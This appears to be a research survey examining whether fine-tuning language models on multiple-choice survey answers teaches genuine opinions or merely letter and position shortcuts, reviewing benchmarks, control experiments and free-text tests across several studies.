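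Spreading the right answers evenly already limits such a model to exactly 25%, whatever its preference. *SCOPE*'s placement is therefore stricter than a fair score requires, and it gives models with different preferences different chance levels. The placement is more useful as a stress test. The MMLU score of Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, fell from 67.0% to 53.3% when the right answers appeared only in places it rarely chose. An experimenter could put the trained opinion in the place the model chooses least often and see whether the model still chooses that opinion.

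The null prompt is most informative about opinion training when researchers run it both before and after the training. If the model goes from picking the first option 30% of the time to 80%, training has added a preference that doesn't depend on any issue. *SCOPE* removes the labels or makes them identical in its main tests, so researchers who want to detect a preference for A have to restore the letters and vary their positions. The null prompt can also miss a shortcut, because a model may have learned to choose A only when the prompt looks like a survey or mentions the death penalty, and meaningless options would not trigger that rule.

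Intermediate versions remove only part of the item. If the statement is removed but the options "agree" and "disagree" remain, a model that has learned to agree with everything should still choose "agree". If the question is removed but the real options remain, a model that has learned a surface feature should still choose the target answer. A model with a stance may also choose it if the options are full sentences.

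*SCOPE* also reports a result that may come from a faulty test. Its two-by-two pilot tested Claude 3 Haiku with the labels removed, the order randomized, both, or neither. Accuracy was 67.6% with neither change, 67.1% without labels and 64.6% with random order, but 23.8% with both. The paper concludes that the model could no longer rely on shortcuts. A fault in the prompt or the scoring is at least as plausible, because each change alone lowered accuracy by at most 3 points and 23.8% is about what guessing would give. A sudden fall to chance is a reason to check the model's raw answers for such faults before drawing conclusions.

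*ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) tests models on NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random options and an arbitrary "right" answer. Each test question followed five solved examples, with all six right answers in the same position. Although the questions had no real answers, all 13 models averaged at least 40%, and some scored above 95%. The models had learned the answer's position from the examples, without any change to their parameters. This is a small-scale version of an opinion training set in which every target is A, and it also shows why prompts for testing a fine-tuned model should not contain solved examples.

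### Asking for words, first with options and then without

Researchers can weaken the letter's influence by having the model write its choice. Wang and colleagues measured how much a model's answers varied over ten option orders, using entropy, which is zero when all ten answers are the same. Written answers were more consistent than the most probable first token in five of the six models. In the Llama 2 7B chat model, the entropy was 1.19 for the first token and 0.41 for the written answer. But that model also refused about half of the questions, and a model that always refuses would have zero entropy without expressing any opinion. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust.

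The ABCD protocol labels every option with the same dash and tells the model to repeat its choice word for word. A small language model then turns the answer and each option into numerical vectors and picks the option whose vector is most similar to the answer's. This takes only one pass through the questions and, in one measurement, used about 3% more computing time than letter answers. The table shows the average accuracy on NonsenseQA under both protocols, where 25% would mean the model found no pattern.

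| Model | Letters | Dashes and written answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-14B (Alibaba) | 81.1 | 35.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 44.4 | 26.8 |

Nowak and colleagues also tried each change alone and found that writing out the answer reduced the shortcut more than replacing the letters did. They acknowledge that the protocol doesn't remove position preferences, which may explain why GPT-OSS-20B still scored well above chance. On five real benchmarks, the variance in accuracy when the right answer moved fell to about a third of its original level on average, but it barely changed on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options.

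In the matching step, a similarity score may confuse opinions such as "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" if the model doesn't copy the option exactly, because they share a word and a topic. A more fundamental problem is that a stance the model expresses only in multiple-choice format easily passes the ABCD test, since the model still sees a list of options. The protocol can show that a model follows the content of the options, but it can't show that the model holds the stance outside the questionnaire.

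To tell a shortcut from a stance, researchers have to remove the answer options. They can ask an open question ("What do you think about the death penalty?"), request an essay or advice, or have the model reply to someone who takes a side. Röttger and colleagues recommend such open-ended tests because people rarely give chatbots survey questions. Researchers need several kinds of task because a model may decline to give its own opinion but still show a slant in an essay.

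### Turning text into scores

A person or a program must then interpret each text answer. When the model has seen the options, this means finding the one it chose. Simple text matching identified the choice correctly in 55% of the opinion answers that Wang and colleagues collected. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters got 35% right without examples and 72% with four. Fine-tuning it on 80 answers labeled by people raised its accuracy to 96%, and fine-tuning it on 1,000 raised it to 99%.

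Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*, found the opposite ranking. Their simplest method picks the option with the highest fraction of its words in the answer, and counts a tie or no match as "none". This method beat their best fine-tuned classifier on 2,047 answers to a psychological questionnaire and two exams. One likely reason for the difference is that Stroligo and colleagues trained their classifiers largely on sentences made from templates, whereas Wang and colleagues used real answers from the models they were testing.

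Word matching can misread answers on opinion scales. If the options are "agree" and "strongly agree" without numbers, the answer "I strongly agree" contains every word of both, so the method would record a tie and discard the answer. It would also count "I can't agree" as "agree". Researchers should therefore test any such method on the actual scale before trusting it.

The scorer also needs a way to record that the model has not chosen, because forcing every text into "for" or "against" would turn refusals into opinions. *xFinder* (2024), a model built to extract answers, returns "No valid answer" when a text is off topic or switches between options without settling on one. QSTN can have another language model judge the response, given the question and the options.

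These tools look for a chosen option, but an essay written without options may never name one. The judge then has to classify the whole text as for, against or neither, which leaves more room for error. Suppose every essay takes a side and the judge is right 90% of the time on both sides. If the true share in favor rises from 50% to 80%, the measured share rises only from 50% to 74%, which understates the change by a fifth.

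Judging errors can also make a model's stance appear to change when it hasn't. Training on single letters may make the model write shorter texts, which a judge may assess differently from long ones. People should therefore check a sample of texts from both the trained and the untrained model, without knowing which model wrote them.

### Controls for the effects of training itself

Three comparison models help show which changes come from the target stance. The figures below are invented. They show the percentage of answers favoring the death penalty, with the lettered answers averaged over different orders of the options.

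| Model | Lettered answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60 | 40 |
| Trained on its own original answers | 61 | 47 |
| Trained on random answers | 51 | 44 |
| Trained on the target stance | 95 | 62 |

The **untrained model** shows which habits the model had before fine-tuning. Stance training raised the share of essays in favor by 22 percentage points over that baseline. But any training on lettered questions might change how a model writes, for instance by making it less likely to refuse or hedge.

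**Training on the model's own original answers** measures this side effect. Researchers record the model's answers to the training questions before fine-tuning, then fine-tune a copy on the same prompts with those answers as targets. The copy gets as much training on the format as the main model, but no new opinion. In the example, the copy's essays still moved 7 points, so subtracting this shift attributes 15 of the 22 points to the target stance.

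The recorded answers should be probabilities averaged over option orders and attached to the options rather than their letters, with the options shown in balanced orders. Copying the letter the model chose in one order would train its existing letter preference into the comparison model. Refusals also need to be handled consistently. Replacing them with the most probable letter teaches the comparison model to answer questions it used to decline, which is appropriate only because the main model learns the same thing.

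**Training on random answers** shows the effect of training when the targets are unrelated to the content. The loss is then lowest when the model gives each option equal probability, so a model that began at 60% should move toward 50%, as in the table. If its essays change as much as those of the stance-trained model, the cause is probably something both runs share, such as a general disturbance from training. The random targets still have to be balanced, because with 20 two-option items, coin flips would put at least 14 targets on the same side about 12% of the time, and the model would then learn a weak opinion.

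All the models should be fine-tuned on the same number of examples for the same number of steps, and each run should be repeated with different random seeds. If two models that differ only in their seed score 10 points apart on their essays, a 15-point difference between single runs is weak evidence.

Researchers can also check the tests themselves by telling the model, before fine-tuning, to answer as a firm supporter of the death penalty, both in the questionnaire and in essays. Its answers should still favor the death penalty when researchers shuffle the options, reverse the scale or negate the statement. If it fails on an item, the item may be confusing or the scoring may be wrong, so the same failure in a fine-tuned model doesn't show that it learned a shortcut.

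## Does success on new survey questions show that a model has learned opinions?

Success on held-out questions, which the model didn't see in training, shows that it did more than memorize answers. It doesn't show that the model would express the same opinions in another format, because the new questions usually label their options with the same letters or numbers as the training questions. Part of the improvement can also come from changes that require no knowledge of opinions, such as spreading probability more evenly over the options.

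### New topics, new surveys and new groups

Suh and colleagues ran the broadest tests. They fine-tuned four base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 3,229 questions from Pew's panel surveys, using the answer percentages of 22 groups such as Republicans, Hindus and people earning less than $30,000. They tested the models on about 500 Pew questions from other rounds of the panel and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different institution runs.

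The researchers score predictions by the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and human answer distributions, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one into the other. If most people chose "very likely", predicting "somewhat likely" gives a smaller distance than predicting "very unlikely". Zero means a perfect match. The table shows two of the four base models and a chat model that the researchers trained for comparison.

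| Model | Pew, before | Pew, after | GSS, before | GSS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 0.308 | 0.109 | 0.383 | 0.148 |

For comparison, giving every option the same probability scores 0.178 on the Pew questions and 0.208 on the GSS. Drawing a new random sample from the same human respondents scores about 0.03 on both, which is roughly the best a model could do. On the Pew questions, fine-tuning closed 47% of the gap between Llama 2 7B's original score and this limit, averaged over the 22 groups. For groups absent from the training data, such as people over 65, it closed 43%.

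Suh and colleagues also checked whether the model uses the description of the group. They asked it to answer as one education group and compared its answers with the real answers of another. With the fine-tuned model, the mismatch grew as the two groups' education levels moved further apart, as it does between real people. The model showed no such pattern before fine-tuning. A rule that always favors certain letters can't produce this result, because it gives every group the same answers to a question. A model almost certainly has to read the options to predict how postgraduates differ from high school graduates on a new question.

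These results are good evidence against the crudest shortcuts. They provide little evidence about format, because the tests varied the topic, the survey and the group but kept the prompt used in training. In that prompt, the group appears as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question ("Which part of the United States do you currently live in?"), followed by the new question with its lettered options. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 70B scored 0.138 with this prompt and 0.209 when instructed in a sentence to answer as if it belonged to the group, a difference larger than its gain from fine-tuning. Testing the fine-tuned models with the other prompt, and with the options reordered, would show how much of the gain depends on the layout used in training.

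### Gains that require little knowledge of opinions

The chat model in the table improved the most, but it started out worse than an even spread across the answers because it put a high probability on one letter, often A. Switching to an even spread would have moved it from 0.308 to 0.178 on the Pew questions, about two thirds of its total improvement there, and would account for about three quarters of its improvement on the GSS. Most of its gain could therefore come from losing a letter preference or excessive confidence.

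This doesn't apply to the base version of Llama 2 7B. It started at 0.173, close to the score for an even spread, so evening out its answers would not have brought it to 0.106. But an even spread is a weak baseline. Many of the prompts end with the option "Refused", which about 1% of people chose in the examples that Suh and colleagues print. If the score counts that option, a model can beat an even spread just by learning to give "Refused" almost no probability. A stricter baseline would use the average human percentage for each place in the list, calculated from training questions with the same number of options. A model that beats this baseline must be using something about the particular question.

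Training on a random quarter of the data produced 72% to 78% of the full improvement in three models. This may be because the models first learn what all survey questions share, such as how divided people usually are, though a quarter of the questions may also be enough to cover most of the relevant opinions.

Wasserstein distance depends on how confident the model's predictions are as well as on whether it identifies the popular answer. When Suh and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B only on each group's most common answer, it scored 0.163 on the Pew questions, hardly better than without training. That model may have learned just as much about which opinions are common, but its confidence worsened its score.

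Jo measured the effect of confidence separately. Jo fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters on 70% of 1,506 Pew questions, used 15% to decide when to stop training, and kept 15% for the test. The original model had a mean distance of 0.22. Jo divided all of the original model's logits by a single number, the temperature, chosen to work best on average. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together and one below 1 moves them apart, but neither changes the order of the options, so the model learns nothing about any question. Changing the temperature alone reduced the distance to 0.17. Fine-tuning reduced it to 0.13 on unseen questions and 0.12 on the training questions.

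A single adjustment of confidence therefore produced more than half of the improvement. It may have done little more than spread the answers almost evenly, since an even spread scores 0.178 on the Pew questions that Suh and colleagues used, although the two question sets differ. The rest of the improvement, from 0.17 to 0.13, probably reflects something about the individual questions. Memorization is also an unlikely explanation, because results on the training and test questions differ little.

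In another experiment, Jo trained a separate model on each of eight topics, such as religion, gender and COVID, and tested it on the others. Training on almost any topic improved results on almost every other. Jo takes this as a sign that opinions on different topics are connected, but a general correction of overconfidence would have the same effect. The differences between topics are more informative. Training on politics or COVID helped most with questions about trust in institutions, which could be because the model learned about opinions or because those surveys use similar answer scales. Repeating the comparison after adjusting the untrained model's temperature would remove the part of the gain that comes from correcting overconfidence.

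### The commonest answer as a rival

When researchers score a model by the percentage of people whose answers it predicts, the simplest baseline ignores the person and always gives the most common answer. Ziaei includes this baseline, and trains on 15 World Values Survey questions and tests on 6 others, with 10,000 answers from people in 12 countries.

The most accurate model was Tulu 3 70B, an open model based on Llama 3.1. Ziaei fine-tuned it with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of a respondent's own answer relative to an answer someone else gave. Its accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%. Always giving each question's most common answer scores 52.6%, which is higher than the model's accuracy before training but 5.3 points lower than its accuracy afterwards. Giving the most common answer in each country scores 63.2%, but that figure is somewhat inflated because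 Ziaei calculated it from the test answers.

An average over six questions doesn't show which questions a gain came from. The table shows accuracy on each question, in percent, for Tulu after training and for Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller model that Ziaei trained directly on respondents' answers.

| Test question | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Tulu, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of family | 89.5 | 89.9 | 88.0 |
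| Men make better political leaders | 31.9 | 24.1 | 39.5 |
| Confidence in religious institutions | 47.5 | 51.4 | 49.2 |
| Confidence in the government | 32.6 | 34.4 | 42.1 |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 9.9 | 60.6 | 52.3 |
| Is it justifiable for a man to beat his wife? | 18.5 | 58.4 | 79.0 |

Qwen's overall accuracy rose from 38.4% to 52.9%, and nearly all of the increase came from the last two questions. Both ask how justifiable something is, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The training set contained one question of this type, on divorce. Qwen may have learned how people in different countries judge such matters, or it may have learned to give low numbers whenever the word "justifiable" appears. Its answers to both questions still varied, so it was not answering 1 every time. Reversing the scale, so that 10 means "never", would help distinguish these explanations.

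Tulu answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents on the last question. This was correct for 79.0% of them, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. Tulu would give the same answer whether it had learned a moral judgment, the most common response or a preference for the number 1. GPT-4o also gave the same answer for everyone without any survey training, so a habit from earlier training is a plausible cause. On the family question, 1 means "very important", so always answering 1 also works well there.

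The descriptions of the respondents also contain some information about their answers. They include a summary of each person's values, which the survey calculates partly from that person's answers on homosexuality and on men as leaders. Without those two questions, Tulu's gain from fine-tuning shrinks from 8.2 points to 5.5.

As accuracy rose, the model's answers became more alike. Ziaei divides the standard deviation of a model's answers by that of the human answers, so a ratio of 1 means the model reproduces the full spread. For Tulu, this ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50. In Nigeria, it was 0.11 after training. Part of the loss is unavoidable when a model gives its single best guess, because people who fit the same description disagree. Ziaei estimates that an ideal guesser given these descriptions would have an average ratio of about 0.31. Tulu's ratio was above this estimate for most countries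 but below it for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, where the model failed to use differences that the descriptions reveal.

Ziaei also drew the model's answers at random from its probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable number. Only 3.7% of Tulu's answers changed, and the ratio rose only from 0.50 to 0.51. The model had therefore put almost all its probability on one number for most respondents. Training still reduced its average distance from the human distributions from 0.69 to 0.55 (on a different scale from the distances above), so the model did learn something about people's opinions. But much of its accuracy comes from predicting what most people answer, which is much easier than predicting who disagrees.

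### New pairs of familiar outcomes

In utility control, success on new questions supports a larger claim because the aim is to change the model's own preferences. Mazeika and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's agreement with the majority of their simulated citizens rose from 73.2% of test questions before fine-tuning to 90.6% afterwards. They describe this increase, along with a reduction in political bias, as evidence of significant generalization.

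Like the training questions, the test questions were choices between outcomes A and B. If the better option appeared equally often under both letters, a model that always answered A would get about half of them right. A letter preference therefore can't explain 90.6% accuracy, and the model must have used the content of the options.

It is less clear how far that knowledge extends. The researchers built all 12,746 questions from 373 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and divided the questions, rather than the outcomes, into training and test sets. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training comparisons on average. A model could therefore do well by learning a score for each of the 373 outcomes and comparing the two scores in a new pair. These scores are a kind of preference, but they may not apply to anything outside the list. Researchers could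 test this by keeping some outcomes out of training entirely. For example, a model trained on comparisons that include a national carbon tax could be asked to choose between a fuel tax and another new outcome.

Part of the increase may also come from weakening the model's habit of picking a particular answer letter. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option came first. It always chose the money when offered $10,000 and the car when offered $1,000. They conclude that models express indifference by always picking A, and normally average over both orders to cancel this effect. If the accuracy test showed each pair in only one order, fine-tuning could have raised the score on close comparisons by removing this habit.

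The evidence on political bias comes from the same format. The researchers calculated utilities, numerical scores for how much a model values each outcome, from its choices between A and B. They placed the model on a map alongside simulated politicians. After fine-tuning, its position changed, but the map doesn't include anything the model wrote in its own words.

They also tested whether preferences stayed the same when the labels A and B were replaced with pairs such as Red and Blue, 1 and 2, or X and Y. The utilities stayed highly correlated across labels, but these tests used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini without utility control. Running them on the fine-tuned Llama would show whether its new preferences also stay the same under different labels.

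Mazeika and colleagues also measure "utility maximization", the extent to which a model acts on its utilities in open-ended settings. It was 36.6% before fine-tuning and 30.0% afterwards, which they describe as mostly preserved. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model's open answers changed to match its new utilities. The old preferences already agreed with the citizens on 73.2% of the test questions, so unchanged open answers would still often match the new utilities. A more direct test would be to check whether the open answers changed accordingly for outcomes whose ranking had changed.

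### Unfamiliar instructions and other tasks

A model can predict new answers well and still fail when the prompt changes, as Centaur did. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) presents the model as a foundation model of human cognition. Live Science reports that Liu and Ding, besides deleting parts of its prompts, gave it multiple-choice questions with the instruction "Please choose option A". Centaur did not reliably follow the instruction, and Liu and Ding see this as a fundamental limitation in how the model understands instructions. Ding told Live Science that when training and test data contain the same shortcuts, "overfitting may go undetected".

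A person told to choose A would normally do so, and a good simulator of people should too. Centaur's failure to do so counts against it as a general model of human behavior. It is weaker evidence that Centaur relied on a shortcut, because a model that had learned real patterns in human choices might also keep following them when told to do something else.

The same test could help assess opinion training if researchers named each letter in turn and showed the options in both orders. Suppose a model trained to favor the death penalty is told to choose B. If it has a strong preference for the letter A, it would answer A in both orders. If it has a strong stance, it might choose "favor" in both orders, so its letter would change. If it follows the instruction, it would answer B in both orders, which would show that it can still follow simple instructions but would not show what it learned from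 the training.

A more demanding test is whether survey training improves performance on a different task. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on World Values Survey answers from ten cultures, defined by language and country. Each culture had its own adapter, a small set of added parameters. Each adapted model then judged whether texts, mostly from social media, were offensive by its culture's standards. The test sets contained 68,607 texts.

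Training on the survey answers did little to help the models detect offensive text. Scores on this task run from 0 to 100 and penalize both missed offensive texts and false alarms. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B improved from 23.8 to 27.2, while the instruction-tuned version fell from 30.0 to 28.0. The share of invalid answers fell from 20.1% to 14.7% in the base version and from 21.2% to 10.8% in the instruction-tuned version. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that the training improved the models' ability to follow instructions but not necessarily their understanding of cultural values. The prompt still offered two numbered options, so practice with short survey answers could help a model answer in the required form.

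If each adapter had learned something specific to its culture, the Korean adapter, for example, should do best on Korean texts. The researchers divide each adapter's score on its own culture by the best score any adapter achieved there, then average the results. The average is 1 if every adapter does best on its own culture. Instruction-tuned Llama scored 0.76 when trained on the survey alone and 0.89 when the researchers added NormAd, a collection of short descriptions of everyday situations and social norms. Two other models improved much less, Gemma 2 9B from 0.81 to 0.83 and Qwen 2.5 7B from 0.92 to 0.94. When the researchers added Wikipedia articles as well, the score was no better than with the survey alone in Llama and worse in the other two.

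Ten identical adapters would also score 1 on this measure, so a high score doesn't prove that the adapters learned distinct values, nor does a low score prove that they became alike. Llama's 0.76 does show that adapters trained on other cultures often did better than the matching one. For that model, learning how a country answers survey questions did not carry over to judging what its people find offensive. The task also requires knowledge that no survey question covers, such as local insults, so it tests much more than whether a stance carries over to a new format.

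### Why did lettered exam answers get worse?

Jo's fine-tuned model improved on opinion questions but got worse at MMLU exam questions. Jo shows results for 15 randomly chosen subjects out of 57. In almost all of them, the model became less accurate and spread its probability more evenly over the answer letters (its entropy rose). Jo hypothesizes that training on answer letters confused the model about letters on other topics.

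Another explanation is that the model learned from its training data to spread its probabilities more evenly. A model trained on percentages as divided as those in the Pew poll on education spending might do this for any list of lettered answers, including on exams where one answer is right.

Flattening the probabilities explains the higher entropy but not the lower accuracy. Jo counts the letter with the highest logit as the model's answer, and dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't change which letter that is. If training had only flattened the probabilities, the model would have given the same answers as before.

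Flattening could still contribute by making it easier for a small preference for one letter to change the answer. Suppose the right answer is C and the model prefers it to A with odds of 3 to 1. If training adds a preference for A that halves these odds, they are still 1.5 to 1 and the model answers C. But if training first flattens the probabilities with a temperature of 2, the odds fall to the square root of 3, or about 1.7 to 1. The preference for A then halves them to about 0.87 to 1, and the model answers A. The next table shows what each explanation predicts.

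| Effect of the training | Entropy over letters | Accuracy with letters | Accuracy without letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker link between letters and content | higher | lower | unchanged |
| Even flattening only | higher | unchanged | unchanged |
| Flattening and a new letter preference | higher | lower, mainly when the right answer has an unpopular letter | unchanged |
| Loss of knowledge | higher | lower | lower |

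Jo's results rule out only the explanation in the second row. The fourth seems less likely, since the model's free answers to two factual prompts, on the capital of France and the scientific method, did not visibly change. But those questions are much easier than most of MMLU. Counting errors separately for each correct letter could distinguish the first explanation from the third. Jo acknowledges that it is unclear how to test the explanations more rigorously.

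In a second experiment, Jo trained the same model on Family Feud, a game show in which people name, for example, something they read besides books. The targets were again divided human answers, such as 49 for magazines and 43 for newspapers, but the model had to produce words rather than answer letters. This time its MMLU accuracy rose and its entropy fell. Learning that people disagree therefore does not by itself make a model less certain about exam letters. The subject may also matter, because Family Feud involves more general knowledge than opinion polls do.

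The other comparison is with the model that Bunn and colleagues trained on lettered exam questions, which was about the same size and became better at choosing letters. Training on letters alone therefore doesn't necessarily cause confusion. The most likely cause is the combination of letters with divided answers, which fits a modified version of Jo's hypothesis. To test this directly, researchers could train one model on the real percentages and another on only the most common answer to each question. If the second model kept its exam accuracy, the divided answers would be responsible.

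In Adilazuarda and colleagues' experiments, survey training also lowered the average MMLU score of instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B from 45.4 to 42.8, although their text describes this as an improvement. Adding NormAd to the survey data raised the score to 50.4, so part of the change probably reflects how well the model follows the answer format rather than what it knows.

### Eight prompts without options

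Jo also tested whether training on letters changed what the model writes. The untrained and trained models each answered eight prompts without answer options, 100 times per prompt. Jo read through the answers for general trends and found no discernible difference. According to Jo, this makes sense because the training only involved letters.

Only two of the eight prompts concerned political opinions, one on the death penalty and the other on universal healthcare. The rest, which included a greeting, a question about the model's favorite color, and requests for a short story and a joke, can reveal large changes in style but not a political stance. After the Family Feud training, for example, the model broke off about a third of its stories and told jokes without the punchline.

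Even on the two political prompts, Jo could easily have missed a moderate change. Suppose 10% of the untrained model's answers favored the death penalty and 20% of the trained model's did. With 100 answers from each model, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points, so this shift would be barely detectable even if someone had classified every answer. Reading the answers for general trends is less sensitive than classifying each one.

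The training also gave little reason to expect a change in one direction. Its targets were the American public's divided answers to hundreds of questions, so a model that matched them perfectly would still not favor one side. If the trained model had learned these opinions in a fully general way, its 100 answers on the death penalty might have become more varied without shifting for or against it on average. Jo's result is therefore consistent with a model that learned only about answer letters, but also with one that learned what the public thinks without learning to argue for it.

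A stronger test would train the model on one side of an issue and compare many essays it writes on that issue before and after training. Training on fixed answers has also changed what some models write, so Jo's argument that training on letters should leave free text unchanged may not hold.

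## When has training on fixed answers changed what a model says outside that format?

Training on fixed answers changed free text most clearly in an experiment where every correct answer was a full sentence that took the same side. Training on single letters or digits has also changed models' answers in other formats, but those tests mostly measured verdicts, single words or numbers instead of paragraphs.

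### One side of six cultural values

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned models on everyday decisions that depend on a person's values, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The decisions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. The questions cover six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare cultures, each with two opposite poles. On power distance, for example, an answer at one pole might be to defend your view against a team leader, and an answer at the other might be to defer to the leader's experience.

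For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each pole, for twelve runs per model. Within a run, the correct answer always expressed the same pole. The training prompts listed the two actions as sentences without letters, each question appeared with the actions in both orders, and the target was the sentence itself, so neither a label nor a position could predict the correct answer. Surface features could still predict it if GPT-4 wrote the actions for one pole in a recognizably different style.

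For the two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 4, the loss compared only the two listed sentences. The loss is −ln[p₁/(p₁ + p₂)], where p₁ is the probability of the target sentence and p₂ is the probability of the other. It depends only on the ratio of p₁ to p₂, so probabilities of 10⁻¹ and 10⁻⁴ give the same loss as 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁷. Training can therefore reduce the loss even if the model becomes unlikely to write either sentence.

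Dierking and colleagues left all questions about work and family, and a third of the rest, out of the training. Their multiple-choice test was already a change of format, because it labeled the actions A and B and the training prompts had no letters. They averaged each action's probability over both orders. After three passes through the training questions, the Llama models preferred the trained pole on 100% of new questions about familiar topics and 99% of those about work and family.

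For the free-text test, the researchers removed the two actions and asked for a view "in a few sentences". Another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated each answer from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is the strongest support for the side the model was trained toward. The average for Llama 3.1 rose from 4.00 to 6.09.

The starting value would be 4.00 whether or not the untrained model was neutral, because each run is scored toward its own trained pole. An untrained model that scores 5 on a dimension counts as 5 for one run and 3 for the opposite run, which average to 4. The two runs also act as a control for each other, because the pair would still average 4 if training had pushed the text toward the same pole whatever the targets were. An average of 6.09 means that models trained toward opposite poles ended up 4.18 points apart on the seven-point scale.

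After 48 training steps, each on one question in one order, the average had already reached 5.54, about three quarters of the way through its total shift. Before any of this training, Llama 3.1 could argue for either pole when instructed to, so the examples probably didn't teach it the values. They seem to have changed only the value it expresses by default.

Stronger training also produced larger changes with a second method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, a reward model learns which answers people prefer, and the language model then learns to earn high rewards. Here the researchers generated the preferences themselves and varied the weight given to the reward relative to staying close to the original model. The average free-text score was 4.42 at the weakest setting, 5.50 at a middle one and 6.16 at the strongest. However, these averages exclude texts that the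 judge rejected as unusable, which made up about a third of the texts at the two strongest settings.

The free-text test closely resembled the training. It used questions from the same collection, and its prompt began almost exactly as the training prompt did, by telling the model that it was answering "a questionnaire about abstract cultural-value choices". The model's stance could depend on that introduction even without a list of options. A harder test would ask for help with a real decision without mentioning a questionnaire. The researchers also ran each setup only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

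### Instructions to take the other side

Dierking and colleagues also tested whether the models could still adopt the opposite pole. For each pole, they gave the model an instruction that described the pole as a principle to follow without exception. A multiple-choice question counts as a success only if the model prefers the matching action under both instructions. The table shows Llama 3.1's results over the course of training.

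| Training steps | Free text without an instruction (7 = trained pole) | Free text when told to take the opposite pole (7 = opposite pole) | Multiple-choice questions where both instructions work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 6.28 | 88% |
| 48 | 5.54 | 5.94 | 27% |
| 1,314 | 6.11 | 4.89 | 0.7% |
| End of training | 6.09 | 5.12 | 0.9% |

When shown the two actions, the final models chose the trained one almost regardless of the instruction, but their written answers still leaned toward the pole the models were told to adopt, with an average of 5.12.

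The last two columns are hard to compare directly because one is an average position and the other is a share of questions. An average of 5.12 could mean that every text leaned slightly toward the requested pole, or that about 69% of the texts adopted it fully and 31% rejected it fully. It is easier to compare the final texts with and without the opposing instruction. Measured toward the trained pole, they averaged 6.09 without it and 2.88 with it (8 − 5.12). The instruction therefore moved the texts by about 3.2 points but changed almost no multiple-choice answers.

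Training thus changed the models' default stance in both formats. It also taught them to pick one kind of option even when explicitly instructed otherwise, but this carried over only partly to free text. This pattern is plausible because every training prompt listed two actions and none told the model to take a side, so ignoring such an instruction never raised the loss.

The models also became worse at identifying which action matched a stated pole, even when the prompt said that their own preference didn't matter. The share of questions where they got both poles right fell from 76% to 11%. The researchers then trained the final models on correct answers to this kind of question, again in multiple choice. Afterwards the models identified both poles on 94% of new questions and followed both instructions on 95%. They still chose the originally trained pole by default on 90%.

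This second round of training also changed free text. When instructed to favor one pole, the models wrote texts that averaged 6.63 toward it, compared with 6.28 for the untrained model. Without an instruction, their texts averaged 5.44 toward the trained pole, down from 6.09. The free-text figures are less reliable for this round because one of the twelve models produced usable text only 21% of the time.

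One weakness of the multiple-choice scores is that they sometimes depend on letters the model would rarely write. The untrained model gave A and B a combined probability of 91% to 95%, but after training this fell close to zero in three of the twelve runs. In the six runs where the letters kept at least 80% of the probability, Dierking and colleagues found that both instructions still worked on at most 0.9% of the questions. The problem is worse after reinforcement learning, where the letters had less than 40% of the probability in most setups. The free-text scores avoid it because they don't use letter probabilities.

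### The same training on political questions

Dierking and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They selected questions on which more than 65% of very liberal Democrats took one side and more than 65% of very conservative Republicans took the other, and did the same for atheists and Protestants. They reduced each rating scale to two opposing answers. The resulting set had 719 political and 97 religious questions, and they used about half for training.

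The untrained model gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the new political questions. After training, the two political models gave their own group's answer 93% of the time on average. Since neither can exceed 100%, the model trained on conservative answers must have reached at least 86%, up from 18% before training. The average on religion was 89%, but that test had only 50 questions.

The model lost less flexibility on the political questions than on the cultural ones. The share on which both instructions worked fell from 46% to 31%, while the share on which the model could match both groups with their answers rose from 13% to 33%. The initial 13% is below the 25% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the untrained model often picked the same answer for both groups.

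These questions are more relevant than travel plans to a stance on something like the death penalty. But the researchers scored only the answer letters in this version, with no free text. The results show that the training carried over to new political questions in both option orders, but not whether the conservative model would write conservative paragraphs.

### From ratings to verdicts on Reddit posts

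Nie, Mai and colleagues (*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, 2025) trained models only on ratings. They wrote 594 first-person statements expressing the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as achievement, security and conformity. The models rated how much each statement motivates them, from 1 (hardly ever) to 6 (consistently).

The researchers first recorded each model's own ratings. To weaken achievement, for example, they changed the target to 1 for every achievement statement and kept the recorded ratings for the rest. To control for the effects of training itself, they trained another copy on the same prompts with every rating unchanged.

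The average rating on new statements about the target value fell by 2.26 points in Falcon3 7B, 2.39 in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.57 in Qwen3 8B. Ratings of the other nine values changed by only 0.18 to 0.56 points on average.

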